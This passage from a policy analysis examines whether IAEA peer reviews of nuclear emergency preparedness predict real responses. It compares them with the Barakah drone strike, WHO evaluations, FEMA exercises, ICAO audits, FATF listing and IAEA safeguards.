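| Later phases | No sufficient mechanism once the rescue services are no longer in charge | Strengthen coordination in the transition phase |
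| Emergency plans | Authorities' plans are not sufficiently coordinated | Write one national plan covering all levels and phases |
| Informing the public | No coordinated crisis communication | Improve the arrangements |

The two findings overlap heavily but are not identical. Both teams saw what can fairly be called the same gap in the later part of an emergency, when responsibility passes from the rescue services to authorities that deal with food, health, waste and the environment. The 2026 team also questioned coordination in the early phase. It asked for a standing mechanism and a national plan, whereas the 2022 team had asked more generally for stronger "coordinated emergency arrangements". On public communication, the EPREV press release is too brief to show whether the team meant the same problem. The full report should make that clear when it appears.

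Measurement also came up in both years. In 2022 the team wanted it better organised and, in its summary, called for "appropriate capacities". In 2026 the EPREV team asked for more laboratory capacity. A strategy for sharing out the work is different from the equipment to do it, but a country with too few laboratories will struggle to carry out any strategy.

These findings do not prove that Finland did nothing in between. An EPREV team would be expected to find more than a regulatory team, because it spends all its time on emergency preparedness while the regulatory team had many other subjects to cover. The government may also have improved coordination without doing enough to meet the standard. In 2022 it was preparing a law to give STUK the task of assessing the country's preparations for radiological emergencies and recommending changes. STUK could not have solved the problem alone, because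 the 2022 recommendation was addressed to the government and the interior ministry has overall authority for emergency preparedness and the rescue services.

The follow-up to the 2022 review took place from 22 to 28 November 2026, less than three months after the EPREV, and should have determined whether the coordination recommendation was still open. STUK's press release does not mention that recommendation. It lists some matters that Finland had not fully resolved in four years, such as separating STUK's role as regulator from the running of a state radioactive waste store, but these are only examples. The recommendation's status will remain unknown until the report comes out in early 2027.

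STUK also wrote that the follow-up dealt with STUK itself and the ministries responsible for health and the economy, but it did not list the interior ministry. If the reviewers did not speak to that ministry, they would have struggled to judge whether coordination with the rescue services had improved, though they may have had the EPREV team's findings.

Whatever they decided, this case will not count against the IAEA's target of no repeated findings, because the agency compares each EPREV only with earlier EPREV missions and Finland had not hosted one before 2026.

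## Whether a good review predicts a good response

The IAEA applies eleven performance indicators to EPREV missions, including a target of no repeated findings. None of them measures how well a host state responds to an emergency, so the agency could meet every target even if the host state's next evacuation failed.

### What the IAEA measures

The IAEA sets out the indicators in an appendix to its guidelines:

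| Indicator | Target | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the host's advance documents | Complete, with the main information reviewers need | The documents, and reviewers' marks from 1 to 5 |
| Match between the self-assessment and the mission report | The host had already identified 75% of the findings that led to recommendations | The two documents |
| Match between reviewers' first impressions and the mission report | First impressions included 50% of the priority issues | The two documents |
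| Time to read the advance documents | 45 days | EPRIMS |
| Team composition | Half the team has audit or evaluation experience; the leader has at least 7–10 years' experience; the team includes a veteran and a newcomer | The IAEA's database of experts |
| Host's feedback | Every participant finds the mission effective and objective, and its findings justified | Host officials' marks from 1 to 5 |
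| Team's feedback | Every member rates the arrangements and teamwork "effective" or better | Reviewers' answers |
| Time to complete the final report | 12 weeks | Delivery date |
| Time to develop the action plan | 2 months | Delivery date |
| Implementation of the action plan | 100% before the follow-up mission | The host's report and EPRIMS |
| Repeated recommendations and suggestions | 0 | The next mission's report |

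Most of these targets measure how smoothly the mission ran. The targets for implementation and repeated findings come closest to measuring an effect on the country, but a host can complete its whole action plan by adopting documents that nobody has tested.

The host's feedback may even discourage useful criticism. At the exit meeting, the IAEA asks officials to grade the reviewers' competence and objectivity, and it wants every official to be satisfied. Their answers can help identify a reviewer who misunderstood the standards. But a reviewer who finds the interior ministry's evacuation plan unworkable also needs a good grade from that ministry.

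The IAEA has good reason to concentrate on process, because serious nuclear emergencies are so rare that most host countries will never have one. The agency can't wait thirty years to find out whether a 2026 mission assessed preparedness well.

Exercises could measure something closer to a real response. Suppose a district takes 70 minutes to order an evacuation in an exercise before the review mission, and 40 minutes in an equally difficult one before the follow-up mission. The improvement would be evidence that people had become better at the task, though not proof that the reviewers caused it. Hosts' exercise evaluation reports may already contain some of the data.

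### The 75 per cent target

The IAEA treats close agreement between the self-assessment and the mission report as a sign of efficient preparation. This makes sense if officials know their own weaknesses and admit them, because the team can then spend its few days in the country on the details.

A high match can also mean that the reviewers, who start from the host's own list, added little to it. Suppose a host lists six gaps. If the reviewers confirm all six and find two more, the match is 75 per cent:

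6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75%

If a more thorough team confirms the same six and finds six more, the match falls to 50 per cent:

6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%

The second team misses the target even though it gave the government three times as much new information. The target for first impressions is flawed in a similar way, because a reviewer who discovers a serious problem during an interview lowers the share of issues that the team spotted in advance. A mission would score best on both indicators if its reviewers learned nothing after they arrived.

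The IAEA could distinguish honest preparation from a superficial review by withholding the host's self-assessment from two reviewers until they had written their first impressions. If they found the same gaps as the host, that would be good evidence that the host knew its own system. This would add almost no expense, although the two reviewers would probably waste some time on questions the host had already answered.

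None of the eleven indicators measures how many problems both the host and the reviewers missed. Nobody can count these problems during the mission, but a later exercise or emergency might reveal some. They are the problems most likely to surprise a government that has had a favourable review.

### The 95 per cent figure for nuclear plants

The IAEA has published a more impressive figure for OSART, its review of how operators run nuclear power plants. It analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 per cent of the issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. These follow-ups usually come 18 months after the main mission.

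The figure is good evidence that operators take the reviews seriously. Greg Rzentkowski, then the IAEA's director of nuclear installation safety, went further, saying the commitment to improvement "illustrates just how effective OSART missions are". But the percentage measures how much of the reviewers' advice the plants were following, and it would be just as high if the advice had made no difference to safety.

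The figure is also hard to interpret because it combines "resolved" with "in satisfactory progress". The plants might have resolved 90 per cent of the issues and been working on another 5 per cent, or resolved half and been working on nearly all the rest.

The 35 follow-ups may not represent every plant that hosted a mission, either. They average five a year, while the IAEA was carrying out six to eight main missions a year when it announced the result. If the earlier rate was similar, some plants had no follow-up in the period. Some of these had probably hosted their main mission too recently to be due for a follow-up, but others may have delayed it because they had made little progress.

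World Nuclear News pointed out that OSART reviewers do not try to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance. To test whether the missions improve that performance, the IAEA would need to compare measures such as equipment failures or operator errors before and after a mission, preferably against the same measures at similar plants that had no mission.

The OSART figure is an even weaker guide to EPREV. A plant manager can usually pay for new equipment and order staff to rewrite a procedure. A recommendation about national coordination may need a new law and the agreement of several ministries, so governments will probably act on a smaller share of their recommendations than plants do in the same time.

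### What reviewers knew about Barakah

The United Arab Emirates is a rare case where EPREV findings can be compared with a later event at the same plant. In March 2015, reviewers examined preparations for an emergency at Barakah, and they returned in September 2019. In May 2026, a drone strike cut one of the plant's reactors off from external power.

The first team noticed how important a loss of power could be. A reactor needs electricity to keep its fuel cool even after it shuts down. It normally draws this from the grid, with emergency diesel generators as backup. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout, and the core may eventually melt. According to the IAEA's *Peer Review of the Arrangements in the United Arab Emirates* (2015), blackouts accounted for most of the risk of core damage estimated in the plant's own risk analysis. The reviewers wrote that this "reinforces the need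 for response resiliency during loss of power events".

The reviewers deserve some credit for emphasising the point, but they had found it in the operator's emergency plan, and called its inclusion there "unique in emergency plans". The operator was also planning to buy portable generators and keep them in bunkers, protected from natural hazards.

The team found more to criticise in the preparations outside the reactor. The operator's plan put the edge of the innermost zone at least 3 kilometres from the plant, while the authorities' plan put it at 5. Police, soldiers and environmental officials would all measure radiation, but no system combined their results. The official in charge was supposed to use the operator's advice to decide on evacuations, although the operator could not see all the measurements. About 17,000 construction workers and other non-essential staff might be on the site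 when the first reactor started up, and nobody had a detailed plan for where they would go.

The UAE had done a lot about this by 2019, according to the IAEA's *Follow-up to the Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements* (2019). A joint monitoring team could put 38 people in the field within 24 hours. The plant's main contractor had enough buses and cars to move 24,575 people, more than three times the roughly 7,000 workers it then employed. The authorities had held full-scale exercises in 2016 and 2017 and trained 1,248 police and civil defence staff.

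The follow-up team closed all six recommendations from 2015, three because the work was complete and three because it expected the UAE to finish. It closed four of the five suggestions and left open the one about how to end an emergency. It also made two new recommendations and two new suggestions.

Reviewers can close a finding before the work is finished. In 2015 they asked for rules on radioactive waste from an accident. The 2019 team closed that finding because it was confident that the nuclear regulator would complete its drafts. It also made a new recommendation that the government approve a national policy on the same waste, which officials had drafted in 2016 but nobody had approved.

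The team also could not examine the most important decision in a nuclear emergency. When the plant reports an accident, an incident commander from the Abu Dhabi Police decides what people outside the plant should do. The IAEA recorded that his procedures for deciding this were secret and "not available to the review team". The authorities also restricted the off-site emergency plan, so reviewers could read it only in Arabic and only during site visits. The commander summarised it for them in English.

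The UAE therefore had a largely favourable follow-up, but a favourable report could not show whether the commander would make good decisions quickly.

### The drone strike of 17 May 2026

The strike started a fire in an electrical generator. Unit 3 lost its off-site power and ran on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). UN News' *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* (2026) reported that the UAE had restored the external supply by the next day. Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal.

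Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, visited the plant about two weeks later. According to Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack* (2026), he said that the authorities had reacted very quickly by shutting down the reactor. The Daily Tribune's *IAEA Chief Says Barakah Passed ‘Trial by Fire’ After Drone Attack* reported his view that the plant's safety systems and emergency procedures had worked under real conditions. Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026) reported that he also called the attack a "serious compromise of nuclear safety". These judgements are compatible, because the attack removed one layer of protection while the staff and the diesel generators kept the next one working.

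The advisory mission that the UAE requested afterwards lasted from 12 to 20 October. According to The National's *Nuclear watchdog praises UAE response to drone strike on Barakah plant* (2026), a team of six visited the damaged areas and the main emergency facilities, read the procedures, and met managers and technical staff from the operator and the regulator. The team concluded that the plant and the authorities had promptly notified others at home and abroad, followed their emergency procedures and kept the public informed. Gulf News' *IAEA highlights UAE's nuclear safety measures and emergency readiness* (2026) reports that the team also recommended improvements, including some to emergency preparedness.

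The mission is better evidence than an EPREV on these points, because its members could compare what people did with what the plans required. But its independence was limited. The mission's leader, Amgad Shokr, also directs the Incident and Emergency Centre, the IAEA office that runs EPREV. The IAEA had also spent more than a decade helping to prepare the response that the mission assessed.

### How much one success can show

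The event tested only some of the arrangements that the earlier teams had reviewed:

| Arrangement | What EPREV teams recorded | Did the strike test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the authorities | The plant must do this within 15 minutes | Yes |
| Informing the public | Plans disagreed in 2015; a single national plan existed by 2019 | Yes, but without a radioactive release |
| Measuring contamination | Joint team could put 38 people in the field within 24 hours | Hardly, because radiation stayed normal |
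| Evacuating workers and residents | Detailed plans existed by 2019 | Probably not |
| Receiving evacuees | Centres could open within two hours and be fully operational within six | Probably not |
| Treating contaminated patients | Hospital had fixed and mobile decontamination units | No |

The diesel generators and the control room operators mattered most in May, and an EPREV largely leaves both to other reviews. The favourable findings about hospitals, buses and reception centres remain as untested as they were in 2019.

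A rough calculation shows how little a success of this kind should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a country's emergency system is strong or weak. A strong system would handle a contained loss of power well 95 per cent of the time, and a weak one would do so 80 per cent of the time, because modern plants start their diesels automatically. After a success, the probability that the system is strong rises from 50 to only 54 per cent:

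0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

Now suppose the accident had required a night-time evacuation, which a strong system would manage 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. A success would raise the probability to 73 per cent:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30) = 0.73

The percentages are invented, but the point doesn't depend on their exact values. An event is strong evidence about preparedness only if a badly prepared country would probably have failed.

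Even the parts that went well may owe little to EPREV. The UAE had new reactors, plenty of money and a busy exercise programme, and it had invited many other reviews. It might have notified the IAEA just as promptly without an EPREV visit. The strike also came nearly seven years after the follow-up, long enough for many of the people the reviewers interviewed to have changed jobs.

Advisory missions like the one in October will also tend to describe successes, because a government that handled an incident badly does not have to request one.

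The Fukushima accident in 2011 was a much harder test, but it can't show whether a favourable EPREV predicts a good evacuation. Although the IAEA had reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in 2007, Japan had not hosted an EPREV before the accident.

### Health reviews and COVID-19

A better test would compare many reviewed countries that faced the same emergency at about the same time. The COVID-19 pandemic allows such a test, because the World Health Organization (WHO) had already arranged voluntary peer reviews of countries' readiness for health emergencies. In these Joint External Evaluations (JEEs), reviewers score a country from 1 to 5 on many indicators of its ability to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as epidemics. Unlike counts of EPREV findings, these scores can be compared between countries.

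Canada's evaluation took place in June 2018, a year before its EPREV and less than two years before the pandemic. The process was similar to an EPREV. According to WHO's *Joint External Evaluation of IHR Core Capacities of Canada* (2019), the government requested the mission, assessed itself beforehand and then hosted a team that included experts from the United States, Mexico and the United Kingdom for ten days in Ottawa, Toronto and Winnipeg.

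Canada did very well, scoring 5 for legislation, for coordination between organisations, and on all four laboratory indicators. Some of its lowest scores were 3s, for measles vaccination and for detecting drug-resistant microbes. The team concluded that Canada could comply with all the provisions of the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which states prepare for and report health emergencies.

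But in the same summary, the team acknowledged that a JEE can gauge only how "conducive" institutional arrangements are to effective action. It also thought that Canada's surveillance and preparedness systems were needlessly complicated, and that this might slow its response to an acute emergency. A pandemic would test that response, but a reader who saw only the score of 5 for coordination would not learn of the warning.

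The team found its scores fully consistent with the reports Canada had been sending WHO about itself since 2011. As with the IAEA's 75 per cent target, this could mean that Canada had been honest or that the reviewers relied on what Canada told them. The team suggested that Canada publish its self-assessment, which is a good remedy.

One country's experience of COVID-19 isn't enough to show whether these scores predict anything. Comparing scores with deaths across many countries is more informative, but the simplest comparison can give the wrong answer.

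Age is one reason. Suppose the virus infects a fifth of the population in each of two countries, and kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of younger ones. If a quarter of the first country's people are over 65, it has 2,650 deaths per million. If a twentieth of the second country's people are over 65, it has 690. The first country's death rate is almost four times as high, although both controlled the virus equally well. Since rich countries tend to have older populations as well as better laboratories, a raw comparison could make a high JEE score look harmful.

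Differences in reporting can have the same effect. A country that suffers 1,000 deaths per million and records 90 per cent of them will report 900, while one that suffers 1,500 and records 40 per cent will report only 600. Good surveillance raises both a country's JEE score and its official death toll. Researchers can reduce this problem by using excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. But for countries that register few of their deaths, researchers have to estimate this figure too.

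A fair comparison therefore needs to adjust deaths for age and under-reporting. It should also allow for income, because money could improve both a country's score and its hospitals even if neither affects the other. It should allow for geography too, because an island can close its borders more easily than a country with busy land crossings.

### Why a high score could fail to predict a good response

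Even after all these corrections, a score might not predict the outcome well. A government may be slow to use a laboratory's excellent equipment. Officials may have clear legal powers to order people to stay at home, but whether people obey depends partly on whether they trust the officials. JEE reviewers can confirm the equipment and the powers in a week or two. They have more trouble judging how politicians will act, and different politicians may be in office when the emergency comes.

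The emergency may also differ from the one the country prepared for. Staff who can contain a local outbreak for three weeks may be exhausted by the second year of a pandemic. Similarly, a country that has practised for an accident at one reactor may face an earthquake that damages several, blocks the roads and knocks out the telephones.

If thirty countries all score 5 for laboratories, that indicator can't explain why some of them responded better than others. The scale might distinguish a country with no laboratory from one with a good laboratory without helping to predict which of two rich countries will cope.

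A review can also improve a country's emergency response without its score predicting that response. Suppose reviewers give a country a 2 for its emergency plans, the government is embarrassed and fixes them, and the country then responds well. The review helped, but the country will appear in the data as a low scorer that did well, which weakens the link between scores and outcomes. To measure the benefit of a review, researchers would have to compare reviewed countries with similar countries that were not reviewed. That is difficult with a voluntary scheme, because governments that ask for a review may already care more about preparedness.

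The same is true of EPREV, which is harder to study because there are far fewer missions, no scores and hardly any emergencies. For now, a favourable EPREV report is reasonable evidence that a country had certain arrangements at the time, but weak evidence that it would respond well. There is no reliable estimate of how well these reports predict a country's response.

### ConvEx-3

Exercises can provide evidence sooner than emergencies. The IAEA runs international Convention Exercises (ConvEx) to practise the Early Notification and Assistance Conventions. The UAE hosted a ConvEx-3, the largest kind, in 2021, with 75 countries and 12 international organisations taking part, and Romania hosted the next in 2025.

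In these exercises, governments practise warning one another, sharing information, and requesting or offering help after an imagined accident. The exercises can reveal problems that reading a plan would not. In March 2015, the same month as its first EPREV, the UAE took part in a smaller ConvEx exercise and found that its draft procedures for requesting and offering assistance needed improvement. The regulator was already working on the changes when the reviewers wrote their report.

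This practice may explain the prompt notification in May 2026 at least as well as the EPREV missions do. According to the IAEA, the regulator's programme for 2019 alone included five ConvEx exercises and eight drills or exercises with the plant's operator. Officials who have sent the same kind of message many times are likely to send it quickly when a drone hits the plant.

However, a ConvEx-3 exercise demands much more of some countries than of others. The host has to manage an imagined accident on its own territory. A government thousands of kilometres away might only have to acknowledge a few messages and decide whether to offer experts. Both would count towards the total of 75 countries, which doesn't show how long any of them took to answer or what went wrong.

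A neighbour that wanted to rely on the exercise would need each country's results separately, including when the first warning arrived, whether the information was correct, and how long the government took to decide on protective action. The UAE's difficulty in 2015 became public because the government mentioned it to an EPREV team and allowed the IAEA to publish the report. Another government could have the same difficulty and not disclose it.

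## Checks with stronger powers than peer review

An EPREV takes place at a state's invitation and results in advice. Some other checks are stronger in at least one way, because governments have a duty to take part, assessors watch people perform, or a bad result has consequences for the state. The five checks below differ in whether a state can refuse, who chooses what the assessors see, whether they test performance, who learns the result, and what happens after a failure.

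### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report to one another about every three years on the safety of their nuclear power plants. Each writes a national report, and the other parties can send written questions about it. Officials then meet in Vienna to discuss the answers.

The latest meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), parties submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to 5,246 (96 per cent) on time. Only 79 got no answer. In Vienna the parties split into seven groups, each with some countries that had large nuclear programmes and some that had none. Each group agreed a report on every member by consensus.

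The right to ask questions gives neighbours a power they lack under an EPREV. Lithuania can ask Belarus in writing how it would evacuate the area around its plant, and Belarus must take part in the exchange. But Lithuania has to work from a report that the Belarusian government wrote, and nobody visits the plant to check the answer.

Consensus probably also softens the results, since a country can presumably object to criticism of itself. The groups identified 207 "areas of good performance" and 164 "challenges". Parties noticed that the groups had applied different standards, despite new checklists meant to prevent this.

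A state can avoid the process by not joining. Iran, which runs a power reactor at Bushehr, is not among the 98 parties. Parties can also neglect their duties without penalty. Thirteen submitted no national report for the 2026 meeting, eleven others, including China, submitted theirs late, and eleven did not attend. The presidents of earlier meetings had complained of the same problem. The 2026 meeting responded by encouraging fuller participation and asking the IAEA to continue its training.

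The missing reports matter less because none of the thirteen countries has a nuclear power plant. But the convention also requires parties without plants to prepare for an accident at a neighbour's plant if it could affect them. Moldova, one of the thirteen, lies between Romania and Ukraine, which both run reactors.

In April, the parties identified emergency preparedness as one of their common issues. They wanted better coordination between national organisations and better communication with the public, much as the EPREV teams advised Latvia and Finland. They also raised cross-border radiation monitoring after natural disasters and armed conflict, and some had taken extra emergency measures because of war. The summary does not name any country whose arrangements fell short, so a country could not use it to tell which of its neighbours are poorly prepared.

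The convention can make an EPREV harder to ignore. National reports are supposed to describe what a government has done about the findings of international peer review missions, so another party can ask why a recommendation is still open, if it knows the recommendation exists. A government that gives a poor answer will not have to explain itself to the other parties again until April 2029.

### Evaluated exercises around US nuclear plants

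The United States does not appear to have hosted an EPREV, but it has a much more demanding check of its own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the federal government made off-site emergency preparedness a condition of running a nuclear power plant. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses state and local authorities near each plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the plant's operator and makes the licensing decisions. FEMA's programme is in its fifth decade, according to its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023).

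Every two years, the operator and the authorities around a plant act out an emergency together. The control room staff usually work in a simulator. They classify the imagined accident and notify the real state and county emergency centres, where officials decide whom to evacuate and what to tell the public. FEMA evaluators watch in those centres and at other sites, such as reception centres for evacuees. The NRC (2026) requires its inspectors to observe the operator independently and then watch it critique its own performance. The exercise can measure the time from the first alarm to the evacuation order.

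The evaluators judge performance against criteria derived from 16 planning standards. The question behind all of them is whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the authorities can protect people living near the plant. FEMA answered it "primarily" from the results of the exercises, according to the Federal Register (1998). The later arrangement between the two agencies, which the NRC has published, bases FEMA's findings on both current plans and joint exercise results. In a 2001 notice, FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, the agency reorganised the criteria into six areas:

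- managing the emergency
- deciding how to protect people
- carrying out those decisions
- measuring and analysing radiation
- notifying the public and keeping it informed
- running support operations, such as reception centres and decontamination

The operator and the local authorities know the date well in advance and usually help to write the scenario, which the federal agencies review. To stop them practising the same accident every time, the NRC requires varied scenarios over eight years. At least one must involve an attack on the plant, and another an accident that becomes serious very quickly. A third must have little or no radioactive release, so that officials do not get used to ordering an evacuation in every exercise.

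FEMA has long sorted the problems its evaluators find into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | A failure serious enough to call into question whether the authorities can protect the public | 120 days, normally with another demonstration |
| Level 2 finding | A failure that would not by itself endanger the public | Before the end of the next two-yearly exercise |
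| Plan issue | A fault in the written plan, not in how people performed | At the next revision of the plan |

Separating plan issues from performance findings is useful, because it tells a county whether to rewrite its plan or to train its staff.

A report from a different federal programme shows how much evaluators can learn by watching an exercise. The Department of Energy (2026) reported on the 2025 exercise at Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research site where several contractors work. The scenario was an incident affecting more than one facility. The department concluded that the site could respond to its hazards and had several strengths, but it also found weaknesses in how the contractors worked together, how staff categorised the emergency, and how complete and accurate the first and later notifications were.

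These weaknesses could compound one another in a real accident. If staff put an emergency in the wrong category, they may not send the required warning. If the warning contains wrong details, the people who receive it may protect the wrong area. A reviewer who only read the laboratory's procedures would have missed this.

FEMA does not grade Idaho's exercise because the laboratory is not a commercial power plant, but it would grade a similar mistake by a county near one. If the county told residents to evacuate into the path of the release, FEMA would probably record a Level 1 finding. A Level 2 finding would be more likely if the county left a minor detail out of a message and everyone still did the right thing.

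Many counties do well. The Salem News (2026) reported that in June 2026 a FEMA official said Columbiana County, Ohio, had "met all their capability targets" in an exercise simulating an attack on the Beaver Valley plant, just across the border in Pennsylvania. The result was preliminary and covered only one county.

FEMA's results become public sooner than an EPREV's, and the authorities under review cannot block them. HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania’s Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise* gives the timetable for the Limerick plant's exercise on 18 November 2025. FEMA had 90 days, until mid-February, to send its evaluation to the NRC, and the public could expect the final report about a month later. FEMA does withhold sensitive material, according to the NRC's *FEMA After Action Reports and Communication Related to Specific Emergency Exercises*.

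A failure can put the plant's licence at risk. Under a federal agreement reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NRC can respond to inadequate preparedness with a notice of violation, a fine, an order or a reactor shutdown. If the NRC finds that reasonable assurance is missing, its rules allow the operator four months to get the problem corrected before the commission decides whether to shut down the reactor. The operator therefore has a strong reason to pay for the county's sirens and training.

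The NRC has been reluctant to go that far. In 1983 FEMA judged preparedness around the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, to be inadequate, and one of the surrounding counties had withdrawn from the planning. The commissioners still voted three to two to let the plant keep running. At Shoreham, on Long Island, local and state officials refused to take part because they thought no evacuation could work. The NRC eventually accepted the owner's own plan and granted a licence, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially. The federal government could not compel local officials to cooperate, and they could fight the plant by refusing.

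An exercise also leaves out much of what makes an evacuation hard. No residents leave their homes, so nobody learns how many would ignore the order or how many people outside the zone would flee and block the roads. James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the Indian Point arrangements for New York State in 2003 and criticised them for aiming more at complying with federal rules than at protecting people. No US accident since the programme began has required a large evacuation around a power plant, so nobody has been able to check how well exercise results predict a real response.

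### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, introduced a voluntary scheme much like EPREV in the 1990s. A state could ask for an assessment of how it supervised its airlines, and the results were confidential. In 1998 ICAO's members agreed to replace this scheme with regular, mandatory audits of every state, starting in 1999. The IAEA's members rejected roughly the same arrangement for nuclear plants in 2011.

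The auditors assess a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. They ask several hundred standard questions on topics such as the country's laws, inspector training and pilot licensing. They mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and ICAO publishes the country's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

Anyone can compare two countries on this scale, which is impossible with EPREV reports. But a missing guidance document and a serious failure to inspect airlines can each count as one unsatisfactory answer, so two countries with the same percentage may pose very different dangers.

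ICAO chooses which states to visit partly by risk, and it sets the questions. The state supplies much of the evidence, but auditors also visit airlines and airports to check whether the state's inspectors do their work. Because inspectors leave records every week, the audit tests an authority's routine performance to some extent, but it doesn't test how the authority would cope with a crisis. ICAO cannot force a state to accept a visit, although other members would then have reason to distrust the aircraft of a state that refused.

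ICAO deals separately with the most dangerous failures. It issues a "significant safety concern" when a state allows an airline or another licence-holder to keep operating below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The state gets a short time to respond. If it does not resolve the concern, ICAO informs the other members and then the public.

Thailand's case shows how this can change a government's behaviour. ICAO's auditors found in 2015 that the country had not properly certified its airlines, and ICAO made its concern public that June. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. The Thai government created a new aviation authority and made its international airlines recertify. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

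ICAO did not need to punish Thailand, because other governments can refuse to let unsafe airlines land at their airports. An emergency preparedness review has no such pressure behind it. Latvia, for example, can't keep out a radioactive cloud from a country with a poor evacuation plan.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. FATF and its nine regional partner bodies assess more than 200 countries and territories. The assessors are mostly officials from other governments, so this is also peer review, but they award ratings, publish their reports and can start a process that ends with FATF publicly listing the country.

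FATF evaluations rate a country's written law separately from its results. One set of ratings covers compliance with FATF's 40 recommendations, for example whether banks must report suspicious payments. The other covers 11 outcomes that the law is meant to produce. A country with an excellent reporting law would score well for the law but badly for effectiveness if its banks filed few reports and its police ignored them.

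To earn a good effectiveness rating from FATF, a country has to show results such as investigations, convictions and confiscated money. FATF's distinction between adopting rules and using them effectively resembles the one between arrangements and capability, which readers of an EPREV report have to work out for themselves. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many were still far from using them effectively.

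EPREV could not simply copy this method. Criminals launder money every day, so assessors have many cases to examine. Nuclear emergencies are rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from exercises.

A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve before FATF considers listing it. If it then commits to an action plan with deadlines, FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF calls on other governments to take protective measures against countries on its "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years. The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022 and left in February 2024, after FATF sent a team to check that its reforms were in place.

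There is reasonable evidence that listing makes governments change their laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, compared listed and unlisted countries in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. She attributes this to banks and investors, who treat listed countries as riskier and so give their governments a financial reason to comply.

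Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold examined that financial cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. Using data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, they estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This effect is very large, but the estimate is probably uncertain because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors might have been leaving anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for such differences, but no statistical method can remove them with certainty.

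Neither result shows that listing reduces crime. A parliament can pass a law to get off the list without giving the police enough staff to enforce it. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. His figure depends on rough estimates of how much criminals earn, but even if it is ten times too low, the policy affects less than 1 per cent.

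Listing can also hurt people who have no influence over the law. To avoid trouble, foreign banks may close charities' accounts or stop handling money that migrants send home. FATF acknowledged such unintended consequences in 2021 and has since revised some of its standards.

Critics also object that powerful countries are less likely to be listed. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not list it. This does not prove favouritism, because FATF considers a country's ratings as a whole and the United States did well on many others. Still, the threat of being cut off from the financial system puts less pressure on a country at the centre of it.

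### IAEA safeguards and the halt in Iran

Safeguards inspectors have the strongest legal powers of the five. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Most are comprehensive agreements, which require a state to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The IAEA also reported that in 2024, 137 states with comprehensive agreements had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

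The inspectors collect evidence that the state does not control. In 2023 they verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and took 565 samples of nuclear material, by the IAEA's count. If someone opens a sealed container, the broken seal is evidence of it even if officials deny it.

This takes a great deal of work. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and visited over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Two standard EPREV missions a year would amount to about 72 person-days of interviews and visits:

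2 missions × 36 person-days = 72 person-days

If a field day means one day's work by one inspector, the IAEA spends nearly 200 times as much time in the field on safeguards as on peer reviews of emergency preparedness. But safeguards inspectors use that time to establish where nuclear material is and what the state uses it for, not to test whether anyone can respond to an accident.

The IAEA also states how much it could establish about each group of countries. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2025, which is the strongest conclusion it draws. It was still evaluating 63 others that had both kinds of agreement. It drew no conclusion for states with an outdated version of the protocol for small quantities of material.

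Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, as the IAEA (2026) noted in a report dated 27 February. The next day a new war began, and the agency stopped all its verification work in the country.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume work. According to the IAEA (2025), by November Iran had let inspectors into almost all the facilities that had escaped the bombing, but not those that had been hit.

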